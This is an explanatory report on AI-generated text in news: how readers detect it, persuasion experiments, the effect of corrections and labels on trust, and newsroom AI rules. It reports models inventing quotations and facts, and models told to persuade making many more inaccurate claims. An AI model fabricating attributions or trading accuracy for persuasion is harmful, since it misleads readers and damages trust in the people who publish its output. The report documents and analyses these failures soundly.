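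The study had only nine readers, so it can't show what share of the public has this skill. The five experienced readers also knew they were looking for AI text, and half the articles were AI-written. In American newspapers in summer 2025, about 5 percent of articles were labelled AI-generated. Out of 1,000 of those newspaper articles, a reader with the experienced group's average accuracy would catch 48 of the 52 AI-generated ones but wrongly suspect about 38 of the rest, so more than four in ten of the articles they suspected would not be AI-generated.

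People can learn to recognize AI-generated text more accurately when they get feedback. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and picked the one written by a human. One randomly chosen group found out after each pair whether they were right, while the other got no feedback until the end. The first group became more accurate and judged their own ability more realistically. Regular chatbot users get similar feedback because they know which text the chatbot wrote, but newspaper readers almost never find out whether their suspicions were correct.

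Failing to recognise AI text matters most when the text is false. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) tested readers' trust in fake news articles about climate change, gender and vaccines. Readers trusted AI-written and human-written articles equally, except that they trusted anti-vaccine articles more when AI had written them.

### Chatbot replies left in print

Sometimes a chatbot's reply to the writer gets into the published text, showing readers that the writer used AI. The *Telegraph* article of May 13, 2026, included an offer of two extra subheadings. In July, an article in *Marie Claire Australia* about the film of *The Odyssey* included a comment that a version felt "a little tighter and more magazine-style". The same month, a Facebook post by the regional news site Bristol Live ended with a note that the chatbot had rewritten the text in a punchy format "based on our previous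 tasks", followed by an offer of more headlines, Tobitt reports.

These signs appear only when someone copies too much or fails to delete a line. They are also a poor guide to accuracy. *Marie Claire Australia*'s publisher said the reporter had used AI to refine the wording, which its policy allows. The *Telegraph*'s stray paragraph misled nobody and disappeared soon after publication, while the invented Poilievre quotation, which had no visible sign of AI, stayed in the *New York Times* for 17 days.

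### Messages and chats that persuade

AI text can change readers' opinions as well as their beliefs about facts. Bai and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans, who rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. A control group read something irrelevant, such as a history of skiing. Compared with that group, AI-generated messages raised support by 3.6 points for a public smoking ban, by 1.8 for an assault weapons ban and by 3.2 across four other policies, including a carbon tax. Messages written by ordinary people did about as well, raising support by 3.4 points for the smoking ban and 2.4 for the weapons ban. The AI models dated from 2022, and newer ones might have been more persuasive, as might professional columnists.

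*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that conversations with AI changed people's opinions more than written messages did. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. A chat with GPT-4o shifted opinions 2.9 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, a 41 percent larger effect. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52 percent. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of chatting with GPT-4o remained.

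Telling the models to supply many facts and much evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive, but it also made the models less accurate. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 percent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation therefore rose from about two to more than nine. An AI with web search rated the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

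Changes to the models themselves often had a similar cost:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Sending the reply that another model predicts will persuade best (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier chats (open models) | +0.3 points, could be chance | +4.9 points |

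The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use invented information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The errors are more likely a by-product of packing so many claims into a conversation. The person in that conversation may still remember the claims as facts.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring added little, only about 0.4 points, but they did find conversation more persuasive. Their very large sample made them more likely to detect a difference of three points.

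None of these three studies tested news articles. Bai and colleagues' messages resemble a short opinion column, although a column has a named author and an outlet behind it. The British chats resemble a long political discussion with a chatbot, but people who ask about the news don't normally get a model instructed to change their minds. The participants were also paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues question how many people would choose to have such conversations. Telling readers that a message is AI-generated may not help much, since labels did not make messages less persuasive in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026).

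### What a correction can undo

A correction often removes only part of a false claim's effect. Psychologists call what remains the continued influence effect, and they usually study it with a story about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdraws this claim. When asked what could have caused the explosions, participants often still point to the liquids. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* reports that corrections typically reduce such answers, but often not to the level seen in people who never read the false claim. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that the effect can persist even in people who remember the correction.

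The evidence is mixed on whether a false claim about a person keeps affecting what people think of them after it is withdrawn. *Did he or didn't he?* suggests that it may do so only if it fits the other things people know about that person. If so, the false Poilievre quotation could well keep affecting what readers think of him, because he really had condemned politicians who switch parties.

A correction also has to reach the people who read the original. Suppose one reader in ten sees it and three-quarters of those change their minds. More than 92 percent of the people who believed the error would still believe it. A note at the bottom of a web page mainly helps later readers, and people who read the quotation in print won't see a correction unless the paper prints one too.

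Publishers have a reason to keep corrections quiet. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues showed 2,862 people simulated Twitter feeds in which a news organisation had published a false report (News Co/Lab, 2023). A retraction by the organisation made their beliefs more accurate than a challenge from someone else did, but it lowered their trust in the organisation. Some loss of trust is reasonable, since the reader has learned that the outlet got something wrong. But an outlet that silently deletes an error avoids this loss and leaves people who have already read the article believing the error.

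### Who gets the blame

When a chatbot misreports a news story, some people blame the outlet that published the original. In the BBC's 2025 survey of 2,000 people in the UK, 35 percent instinctively agreed that the news source should be responsible for errors in AI-generated news, Ponsford reports. On who should take charge of the problem, 36 percent said AI providers should ensure accuracy, 31 percent said the government or regulators should set and enforce rules, and 23 percent said news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name, even if an AI summary caused the error.

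Most people do not hold the outlet responsible, but a sizeable minority do. The BBC concludes that a chatbot's error can reduce confidence in the outlet it names. That is plausible, but the figures measure opinions about responsibility, not whether trust falls after an actual error. The BBC also has an interest in showing that chatbots harm it.

The blame can be undeserved. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini named a satirical segment on Radio France as its source and linked to a *Telegraph* video. A reader who took the satire for reporting might think less of Radio France, which had no part in writing the answer. The case is different when a newsroom uses AI itself. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a separate survey of 2,000 British adults in 2025, found that people hold media brands directly responsible for how they use AI, although 63 percent look to government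 and independent regulators for oversight.

Americans put relatively little blame on local news for spreading misinformation in general. The American Press Institute found that 35 percent of teens and adults think local news bears a great deal or quite a bit of responsibility, compared with 66 percent for politicians and 55 percent for social media companies. The heaviest users of AI in the American audit also include local papers, so some AI-written errors appear where readers are least likely to expect them.

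### Readers who doubt or never see the error

Many errors never reach most of the public. In a survey of 1,690 American adults, Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) found that 61 percent never get news from chatbots and only 4 percent often do. About a quarter seldom or never use news websites or apps either.

People who use chatbots for news are often wary of it. According to Pew Research Center, about half of them at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, and only 24 percent find it easy to tell what is true. MediaPost's *When AI chatbots become the trusted news source* reports that in the Digital News Report 2026, an international survey, 37 percent of people trust most news most of the time and 20 percent trust news from chatbots. Among chatbot users, 44 percent trust news from chatbots. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that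 some users get a quick idea of a subject from chatbots but still turn to established outlets for important stories. This habit protects them from chatbot errors, but not from AI-written articles that established outlets publish without saying so.

People are also fairly good at separating true news from false. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments with 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants rated true stories 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false ones. If ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen true story would be rated higher than a randomly chosen false one about 79 percent of the time. Participants were better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones, so they tended to err towards doubt.

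Fact-checkers had examined the false stories in those experiments, but many errors in AI-written articles are much less conspicuous. The *Advocate-Messenger*'s statement that it printed five days a week would make few readers suspicious. A reader who doubts everything a little might doubt that too, but no more than the true sentences around it.

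## What labels and scandals do to readers' trust

People can trust an article, the outlet that published it, or journalism as a whole. A reader who learns of the invented Poilievre quotation may stop believing the article, become wary of the *New York Times*, or decide that newspapers in general are unreliable. Most studies of AI and trust focus on one of these levels, so results that seem to conflict sometimes concern different levels.

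Columbia Journalism Review's *The trust trap* argues that trust was never a good measure of journalism's quality. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable the text is, so more trust is not always better. In the audit of American newspapers, researchers found errors far more often in articles labelled AI-generated than in those labelled human-written. Readers who believed both kinds equally would trust the first kind too much, and a notice that made them more careful would help them. The same notice would do harm if it made them doubt an accurate story because a reporter had used AI to fix the grammar.

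### The transparency dilemma

Readers want newsrooms to disclose their use of AI, but trust the work less when they do. Researchers call this the transparency dilemma. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* cites a survey led by the nonprofit Trusting News in which 94 percent of news readers wanted to know when reporting involved AI.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, used two experiments with 4,976 people to measure how much labels lower readers' ratings of headlines. The first, in August and September 2023, showed Americans 16 headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Half the headlines were true and half were false. Half were also the articles' original headlines, and ChatGPT wrote the rest from the same articles. Participants rated either how accurate each headline was or how willing they would be to share it, on scales from 1 to 6. The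 table combines the two ratings.

| Label | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| "Generated by Artificial Intelligence", on AI-written headlines | −0.17 |
| The same label, wrongly put on human-written headlines | −0.12 to −0.20 |
| "False", on false headlines | −0.56 |

The AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so it did not help people tell them apart. It also lowered ratings of human-written headlines about as much as those of AI-written ones. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, and the label roughly cancelled that advantage.

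The second experiment, in March 2024, tested what people think the label means. Some participants were told that AI had only improved a journalist's wording, and others that it had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. In both groups the label had no detectable effect. It lowered ratings by 0.08 points among participants told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and by 0.10 points among those given no explanation. People therefore seem to assume full automation unless told otherwise. All these effects are small, and they were measured when fewer people had used a chatbot.

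### Trust in the outlet

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon tested labels on whole articles. They gave each of 1,483 Americans one of three AI-generated stories, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. The publisher was a made-up organisation called Intelligent Press. A random half saw a label saying that the organisation had used AI to generate the article, and a random half saw a list of sources with links at the end.

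On a scale from 0 to 10, people who saw no AI label rated the organisation's trustworthiness at 5.9 on average, and those who saw one rated it at 5.5. The difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen reader who saw the label would give a lower score than one who did not about 55 percent of the time. Ratings of the article's accuracy and fairness hardly differed between the two groups.

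The wording probably made the effect larger than a milder label would have. Altay and Gilardi point out that the label described a fully autonomous system that finds, selects and produces the news, the kind of use that put people off in their own experiment. The invented outlet also matters, because participants knew almost nothing else about Intelligent Press, while someone who has subscribed to a newspaper for twenty years has other evidence about it. On the other hand, the outlet's name may have made some people in the unlabelled group suspect AI, which would shrink the measured difference. Nearly a fifth of the comments from people who had seen no label mentioned AI.

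Another experiment found the opposite pattern. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes a study by Merle, Krueger and Schneider that compared labels saying AI had "influenced", "assisted" or "generated" a text. The 415 participants found the text least credible with "generated" and most credible with "influenced", but the wording did not affect how credible they found the source. They rated a news agency as more credible than a blog whichever label appeared. This experiment varied the stated degree of AI involvement, which mostly concerns the text, while Toff and Simon varied whether an unknown organisation admitted to using AI at all.

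In Toff and Simon's experiment, the label lowered trust most among people who already trusted the news and who knew most about how journalists work. It made no difference among people who did not trust the news at all, perhaps because their scores had little room to fall. *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection*, an experiment with 2,011 Americans, instead found that people resisted news attributed to AI regardless of their earlier trust in the media. Both results suggest that people who distrust journalists would not welcome AI as a neutral alternative.

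The list of sources largely removed the label's effect, which gives newsrooms an easy remedy, but it may not make readers' trust more justified. Ding and colleagues found that even random links can raise trust in chatbot answers, and that few people check them. A source list helps readers who open it, and it helps critics and rival reporters find errors. It may mainly reassure everyone else, even if the model misread every source on the list.

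### How much to disclose

More detailed labels could help readers judge whether AI had done anything that matters. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared three levels of disclosure with 40 people recruited around a research institute in the Netherlands. ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written each article. In the first session, everyone read four articles without a label. In the next two, one group saw a one-line label on every article and the other saw a detailed label. The detailed label listed the tasks AI had done, stated that people had reviewed the text and gave an address for reporting errors.

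After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source. At the end of each session they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet. The researchers left out six people who had not noticed or read a label, although the instructions had told everyone to read it. These are the results for the other 34:

| | No label | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (3 to 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
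| Trust in lifestyle articles (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source they checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Only the detailed label lowered trust scores, and only for lifestyle articles. It also had the lowest subscription rate, although the drop was statistically significant only where AI had written most of the text. In those sessions, 4 of 18 people said they would subscribe. Readers checked sources more when they saw either label, but the increase was statistically significant only for some kinds of article.

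The order of the sessions weakens the comparison between labelled and unlabelled articles. Because the unlabelled session always came first, people may have saved tokens at the start and used them later, and several said they had used one because it was the last article. Interest in the topic was also a more common reason for checking than distrust. The comparison between the two labels is less affected by order, since both appeared in the later sessions.

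But the detailed and short labels differed in content as well as length. For lightly edited articles, the short label mentioned "an extra layer" of editing, while the detailed one listed structuring, language refinement and suggestions for fact-checking. A reader could reasonably conclude that AI had done more. The lower scores may therefore reflect how much AI use the label described, and a long label about one minor task might not have lowered scores.

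Asked which version they preferred, 22 of the 34 chose the detailed label and 11 the short one. Eight of those 11 suggested a short label that opens to show more. Prajod (2026), in *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers*, draws on the same interviews to argue that newsrooms design disclosure for their own professional standards and not for readers. The paper, presented in June, illustrates six designs that participants proposed:

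- a detailed statement with the AI's main tasks highlighted;
- a short label with a button that opens the details;
- a statement about the whole outlet's use of AI;
- a bar or shaded page showing the proportion of AI work;
- a seal for responsible use, like those on organic food;
- a notice that an article involved no AI.

The button addresses the complaint that readers skip long notices as easily as cookie banners. A proportion is less useful because it doesn't show how important the AI-written part is. A model that wrote 30 percent of an article may have supplied background the reporter already knew, or it may have supplied the only quotation. The last two designs would also need someone to verify them, because a dishonest publisher could display a seal as easily as an honest one. The six designs are suggestions, and the paper does not test whether any of them avoids the loss of trust.

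Some researchers use conjoint experiments, which vary several features of a news item at random and estimate how much each one affects people's judgement. Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026), in *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, used this method with 683 people to test disclosures that named the task AI had done. Every such disclosure lowered perceived trustworthiness, though the size of the effect varied from reader to reader. Altay and Gilardi, by contrast, found no detectable harm when AI had a limited role. The results may differ because comparing items by their features draws more attention to the AI than reading a headline does.

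Valenzuela, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in Chile on how generative AI in news affects credibility and what people choose to read. Prajod cites the study as one of the sources for current advice on disclosure, which is to mention human oversight, name the responsible editor and offer a way to report errors. The detailed labels in the Dutch experiment followed most of that advice and still did worse than a one-line label. The advice can still be sound, because an address for reporting errors can lead to corrections even if it does nothing for trust.

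Evidence from newsrooms is more mixed than the laboratory results. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes research with Benjamin Toff in which 10 newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland put disclosures on actual stories. Many readers were already worried about AI in general, and a better-worded label can only partly address that worry.

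### What a missing label suggests

Labelling only some AI text could mislead readers about the rest. Research on fact-checking found that when only some false stories carry a warning, people believe the unmarked false stories more. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. Readers might similarly assume that a human wrote any article without an AI label, and trust it more than they should.

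How wrong they would be depends on how many AI articles carry a label. If *a* is the share of articles that are AI-written and *d* is the share of those that disclose it, the chance that an unlabelled article is AI-written is

*a*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ad*).

The table assumes that the true share of AI-written articles is 9.1 percent, the American audit's figure. Its second row uses the audit's disclosure rate, 7 in 200.

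| AI articles with a label | Chance that an unlabelled article is AI-written |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1% |
| 3.5%, as in the audit | 8.8% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 1.0% |

At the audit's rate of disclosure, readers can infer almost nothing from the absence of a label. Yet labels are common enough to suggest that labelling is systematic. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that an average of 24 percent of people across nine countries had seen a label in the past week saying that AI had helped make some content.

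Altay and Gilardi tested whether labelling only some AI-written headlines changes how people rate the others. In one version of their first experiment, half of the AI-written headlines had a label, and people rated the unlabelled ones about the same as when no headline had one. This is somewhat reassuring, but participants saw just 16 headlines in a few minutes. Someone who reads a newspaper every day for a year, and regularly sees its labels, has much more opportunity to learn to treat unlabelled articles as written by people. The second experiment can't settle the question because it labelled every AI headline and told participants so, which made it correct to take a missing label as a sign of human writing.

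Partial labelling also rewards publishers that hide their use of AI. Suppose an outlet loses 0.4 points of trust by disclosing its AI articles, as in Toff and Simon's experiment, and 4 points if readers discover that it hid them. Hiding them then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 10 percent. The 4-point figure is hypothetical, but because disclosures are so rare and readers have so little chance of recognising AI text, the incentive probably favours silence. Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* advises newsrooms to disclose anyway, and to explain how they use the tools because a label alone may not build trust.

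### Why surveys cannot isolate AI

Trust in journalism as a whole is low in many countries. In the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, 37 percent of people surveyed trust most news most of the time. An Ipsos survey in Chile put trust in journalism at 24 percent, although 62 percent recognised journalism's importance to democracy, according to El Mostrador's *Chile valora el periodismo, pero desconfía de él* (2026). The two figures for trust come from different questions, so they do not show that Chileans trust the news less than people elsewhere.

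Trust in news began falling before language models could have caused it. Toff and Simon describe trust as low and falling in many places, citing studies from 2018 and 2019, several years before ChatGPT. AI may since have sped up the decline, but a graph of trust over time cannot show this, because elections, wars, political attacks on the press and changes on social media affect the same people in the same years, and there is no comparable country without AI.

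Most readers also don't know when they have read an AI-written article. An undisclosed article can still reduce trust if readers notice an error in it, but they may blame a careless reporter rather than AI. Other people may trust the news less because they have heard about AI fakes, even if they have never read one. In a survey question about trust in the news, both cases appear simply as lower trust.

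When people tell Pew Research Center that they see inaccurate news in chatbots, they are reporting what they believe they saw. Their answers don't measure how many errors there were or how the errors affected their trust in newspapers. People who already distrust newspapers may also be more inclined to try a chatbot, in which case low trust would be a cause of AI use rather than a result. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes the share of the public that gets news from chatbots as small but growing, which limits how much chatbots could have changed overall trust figures so far.

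### The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment

An experiment can isolate the effect of AI by changing what a randomly chosen group of people knows about it. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took a short quiz. One group saw three pairs of pictures and had to identify which were AI-generated. The other group saw only real pictures and had to name the country where each was taken. The AI quiz was much harder, with 28 percent of answers correct, compared with 88 percent for the other quiz.

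The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It lowered trust in each of the six outlets and platforms in the survey, from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to TikTok, by about 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations. In their 2025 working paper, Campante and colleagues put the fall in trust at 0.1, which matches the combined index of all six. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* averaged 2.9 out of 3 in the control group, and the quiz lowered it by about 0.02 points.

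Readers who had taken the AI quiz nevertheless made 2.5 percent more daily visits to the newspaper over the next three days, but the effect faded and was no longer statistically clear after the fifth day. The increase came from people who already read the paper heavily, while light readers' visits did not change. Five months later, subscribers in the AI group were about one percentage point more likely to have kept their subscriptions. The published averages imply that roughly 29 of every 1,000 subscribers in the AI group had cancelled, compared with roughly 41 of every 1,000 in the other group.

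Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate signals about the world. AI adds noise to every outlet, but a trustworthy outlet can keep some of it out. Suppose, for illustration, that the variance of a good newspaper's errors is 1 and that of its rivals is 4. If AI adds 2 to the rivals' variance and only 0.2 to the newspaper's, the newspaper becomes less reliable, but its rivals' variance goes from four times its own to five times. The newspaper becomes more valuable relative to its rivals even though readers trust it less. If it keeps out only half of the new noise, its variance rises to 2 and its rivals' is only three times as high, so its advantage shrinks.

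The researchers ruled out some other explanations. People in the control group who found their quiz hard did not read more afterwards, so difficulty alone was probably not the cause. The AI group did not click on more articles about AI either. But the participants had chosen to take a quiz, and 94 percent were subscribers. One of the four researchers works for the newspaper, which has a commercial interest in the result. The researchers estimate that the higher retention would be worth €456,000 a year.

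The stimuli were images, which pose a different problem from plausible false sentences. Readers know that a photograph can be fake and may turn to a newspaper to check it, but they have less reason to suspect an ordinary paragraph in that newspaper. The quiz also told people about fakes elsewhere. A reader who discovers an invented quotation in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* would learn that the paper itself had published false material, and in that case the model predicts a smaller gain or a loss.

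The effect on attitudes may not last. In February 2026, the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust. Retention is harder to dismiss because it measures what subscribers did, though people can also stay subscribed out of habit.

### Measured effects and forecasts

Nobody appears to have surveyed the readers of Ars Technica or *Berlingske* before and after their scandals. The closest evidence comes from the simulated Twitter feeds described earlier, where a news organisation lost trust by retracting its own false report. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) reports an experiment in which general information about generative AI made online news seem less believable. A scandal could have both effects, because it exposes a particular error and draws attention to AI, but we can only guess how much trust readers would lose, or for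 how long.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| An AI label lowers trust in an unfamiliar outlet | Measured in a single sitting, with an invented outlet |
| Seeing AI labels lowers trust in the news generally | Measured by Altay and Gilardi, who found no change |
| Awareness of convincing AI fakes lowers trust in news | Measured with images; a small and perhaps temporary fall |
| AI text has already lowered trust in journalism | Not measured |
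| Trust will fall further as AI text spreads | A forecast |
| Trusted newspapers will gain as other sources get worse | A forecast, with support from one newspaper's readers |

A newspaper could test some of this with text by putting AI labels on the same articles for a random half of its subscribers, then comparing visits and cancellations over a year. This would show how disclosure affects an outlet that readers already know, but not how AI has affected journalism as a whole, because both groups would hear about the same scandals.

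## What newsrooms allow, forbid and check

Newsroom rules on AI differ mainly in whether they control the wording of the published text, the review a draft must get, how a reporter takes material from a source, or the name on the story. Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) reports that most newsrooms with an AI policy ban generative AI for writing.

No study has shown that any of these rules reduces errors. In the American audit, the two newspapers known to prohibit AI had each published at least one flagged article, but two are too few to judge a policy by. Readers can still ask whether following a rule would have prevented a known failure.

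| Rule | A failure it would have prevented | Main cost | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI wording in published text | Another critic's phrases in a *New York Times* review | Writers lose harmless help with grammar and phrasing | Someone recognises the style or runs a detector |
| AI may draft, but staff must check | A reading list of books that do not exist | Checking can take longer than the drafting it replaces | An error or a stray chatbot reply appears in print |
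| No AI between a source and what the article attributes to it | The invented Poilievre quotation | Reporters must read or watch the source themselves | Someone looks up a quotation that turns out to be wrong |
| No reporter's name on an AI-generated story | A byline on a story the reporter never saw | Readers have no named person to hold responsible | The reporter sees the story |

### Bans on AI wording

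The *Financial Times* code bars AI from writing article text, except in unusual circumstances and with approval. *The Sydney Morning Herald* bans AI from writing stories for publication, and Crikey's guidelines prohibit any use of AI. States Newsroom, a network of non-profit American news sites, adopted a policy in May 2026 against publishing AI-generated stories or commentary, according to *Our pledge to the people of Kansas* (2026).

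Editors usually learn of a breach because someone recognises AI's style. Tobitt reports that in Crikey's case, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, complained on LinkedIn. The *Herald* listed several signs in the column it removed, including groups of three, unnecessary jargon and short sentences of the form "It is not this. It is that". A writer who knows these signs can edit them out, so the ban is easiest to enforce against people who are careless or admit what they did.

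A ban on AI-written text also doesn't control what goes into a reporter's notes. *Berlingske* prohibited AI for "direct article production" but allowed it for research and summaries, and its invented professors came from a tool that someone had meant to use for a summary. Ars Technica already banned unlabelled AI-generated material when it published the false Shambaugh quotations. The ban covered them, but a reporter who believes a quotation is real doesn't know he is breaking the rule.

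### Ars Technica's rule on sources

Ars Technica's revised rule applies at an earlier step, when a reporter uses AI to prepare material attributed to a named source, which can't happen by accident. Reporters may not use AI to "generate, extract, or summarise" such material, even for a paraphrase or a description of someone's views. They must take it from interviews, transcripts, statements or documents that they have reviewed themselves.

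This rule would have barred Benj Edwards from trying to extract passages from Shambaugh's post with an AI tool. It would also have ruled out the *New York Times* reporter's purported transcript and the summaries behind Vandermeersch's newsletter. It would not have applied to the reading list, because nobody attributed the invented books to an interviewed source.

The rule adds the most work when sources are long. A reporter with a four-hour council recording may not have a model pull out the mayor's remarks on parking, even if the reporter then checks them against the recording. A looser rule could let reporters use a model to find the relevant passages, provided that they copy the words from the original themselves. This would save most of the time, but it depends on reporters doing that copying, which they failed to do in the known cases. Breaches are also hard to detect when a quotation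 is accurate, because it looks the same whether the model or the reporter copied it.

### Cleveland.com's case for AI drafting

Are Media, which publishes *Marie Claire Australia*, lets reporters refine their wording with AI. Cleveland.com, the website of the *Plain Dealer*, goes much further. In January 2026 its editor, Chris Quinn, set up an AI version of the rewrite desk, where newspaper staff once turned notes from reporters in the field into prose. *AI Rewrite Specialist*, an advertisement for the job of running it, offered $65,000 to $70,000 a year. The desk works like this:

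1. A reporter gathers the facts and quotations and types up notes.
2. The specialist, Joshua Newman, has an in-house version of ChatGPT turn them into a draft.
3. Newman checks and edits the draft.
4. The reporter reviews it before publication.

Quinn first argues that AI lets the paper cover places it had largely given up. The paper closed most of its outlying bureaus more than a decade ago. The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (2026) reports that the newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71, and that the desk mainly handles short stories from three suburban counties. Quinn also says AI brings in money that helps the paper keep its staff. One tool turns reporters' podcasts into articles, which by his count drew more than 10 million page views in 2025.

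He also argues that reporters who don't have to write can do more reporting. In a letter to readers quoted by The Lamp, he says the desk has freed "an extra workday for them each week", which they spend meeting people. Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County, used the time to sit at kitchen tables with farmers worried about a proposed land deal. An AI tool that scans transcripts of school board meetings also alerted her to overcrowding at a high school, which led to a news story and then a longer feature on the area's growth.

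That second example strongly supports using AI to find stories, but not letting it write them, since Drown wrote the overcrowding story herself. The two uses may still be connected. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), the newsroom's earlier AI tools turned up so many leads that reporters spent more time typing than ever.

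### What is known about output and errors

Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told Columbia Journalism Review that reporters were producing the same number of stories a week as before and had gained a day for reporting. The Washington Post reports that reporters in the three counties are expected to file four stories a day. Both can be true if these reporters already wrote that many, or if the target applies to only a few people. Atassi's paper has not published before-and-after figures that would settle the question.

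Four stories a day leave little time for checking. If one reporter covers each county, Newman receives 12 stories a day, or one every 40 minutes. At four minutes a claim, checking ten claims in each story would leave him no time to edit. A proper review is still possible, because short items may contain only ten claims and the reporter checks them too, but it relies heavily on reporters who are trying to finish three other stories.

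In February, only weeks after the desk began, Atassi said that the model does invent things, most often in quotations, but that no such error had been published. A staff member told the *Post* that AI stories had minimal guardrails, which Quinn disputed. Neither side has offered an audit. At CNET, most of the errors that editors had missed came to light only in an audit. Even if an audit of 100 stories found no errors, the share of all stories with errors could still be as high as about 3 percent.

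Quinn wrote in his letter that "Reporters get the final say", but in the most visible failure so far, a September story ran under Kaitlin Durbin's name without her having any say over it. A publishing system could prevent this by adding a reporter's name only after that reporter had approved the final text. If the reporter was away, the story would have to wait or run under the desk's name.

Readers can't tell from a Cleveland.com byline who wrote the sentences, even when the byline is correct. An AI-drafted story carries only the reporter's name unless the reporter did very little, such as forwarding a press release. The reporter then shares the byline with the Express Desk. Quinn compares AI to Microsoft Excel, whose use nobody discloses. The comparison fails where it matters most to readers, because Excel doesn't choose an article's words or tend to invent quotations.

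### Objections from journalists

Some staff at the *Plain Dealer* fear that AI will eliminate jobs, turn the paper into a "content farm" and deprive young reporters of practice. One said they had been marked down in a performance review for using AI too little. Nick Diakopoulos, a Northwestern University professor who studies AI in journalism, told the *Post* that readers might learn what happened in their community but not why it mattered. Quinn replies that people still write the more complex stories. He has also suggested giving the rewrite job to recent graduates so they learn what makes a good story. That would give them editing practice, but a graduate who has written few stories may not notice what a model has left out.

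The argument about extra coverage is weaker at McClatchy, whose "content scaling agent" rewrites stories its reporters have already published. Eric Nelson, a McClatchy executive, promoted it as a way to find "new audiences, angles and entry points", according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. Readers may get a more convenient version, but no new reporting. What’s New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis* says traffic to these stories looks promising, but subscriber figures less so.

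Bylines caused much of the conflict there. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, reports that the AI versions at the *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania first carried a generic byline, then the names of real reporters from February 2026. Staff began discussing a union in April. At the *Sacramento Bee*, more than 30 journalists told management in March that they would withhold their names from such stories. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the paper's editor met union leaders five days later and confirmed that AI-generated stories would not carry reporters' names.

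Removing reporters' names protects them from answering for sentences they did not write. It helps readers less, because they may learn that no reporter vouches for the story without learning who does. An editor's name would help them more than a generic label, provided the editor had checked the text.

### Rules that someone can enforce

Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, points out in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* that a publisher can ignore or rewrite its own guidelines. The head of the Danish outlet Zetland told Columbia Journalism Review that he doubted anyone ever looked at the outlet's policy, and that shared habits mattered more. But if a publisher breaches a union contract, an outside arbitrator can rule on it.

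| Where | What the company accepted |
|---|---|
| Politico, 2024 | 60 days' notice and bargaining before introducing AI tools that materially affect jobs; human oversight of AI in newsgathering |
| McClatchy papers in Washington State and Idaho, July 2026 | No AI to replace staff or impersonate journalists, or to do members' work without their direct control; no discipline for a chatbot's mistakes |
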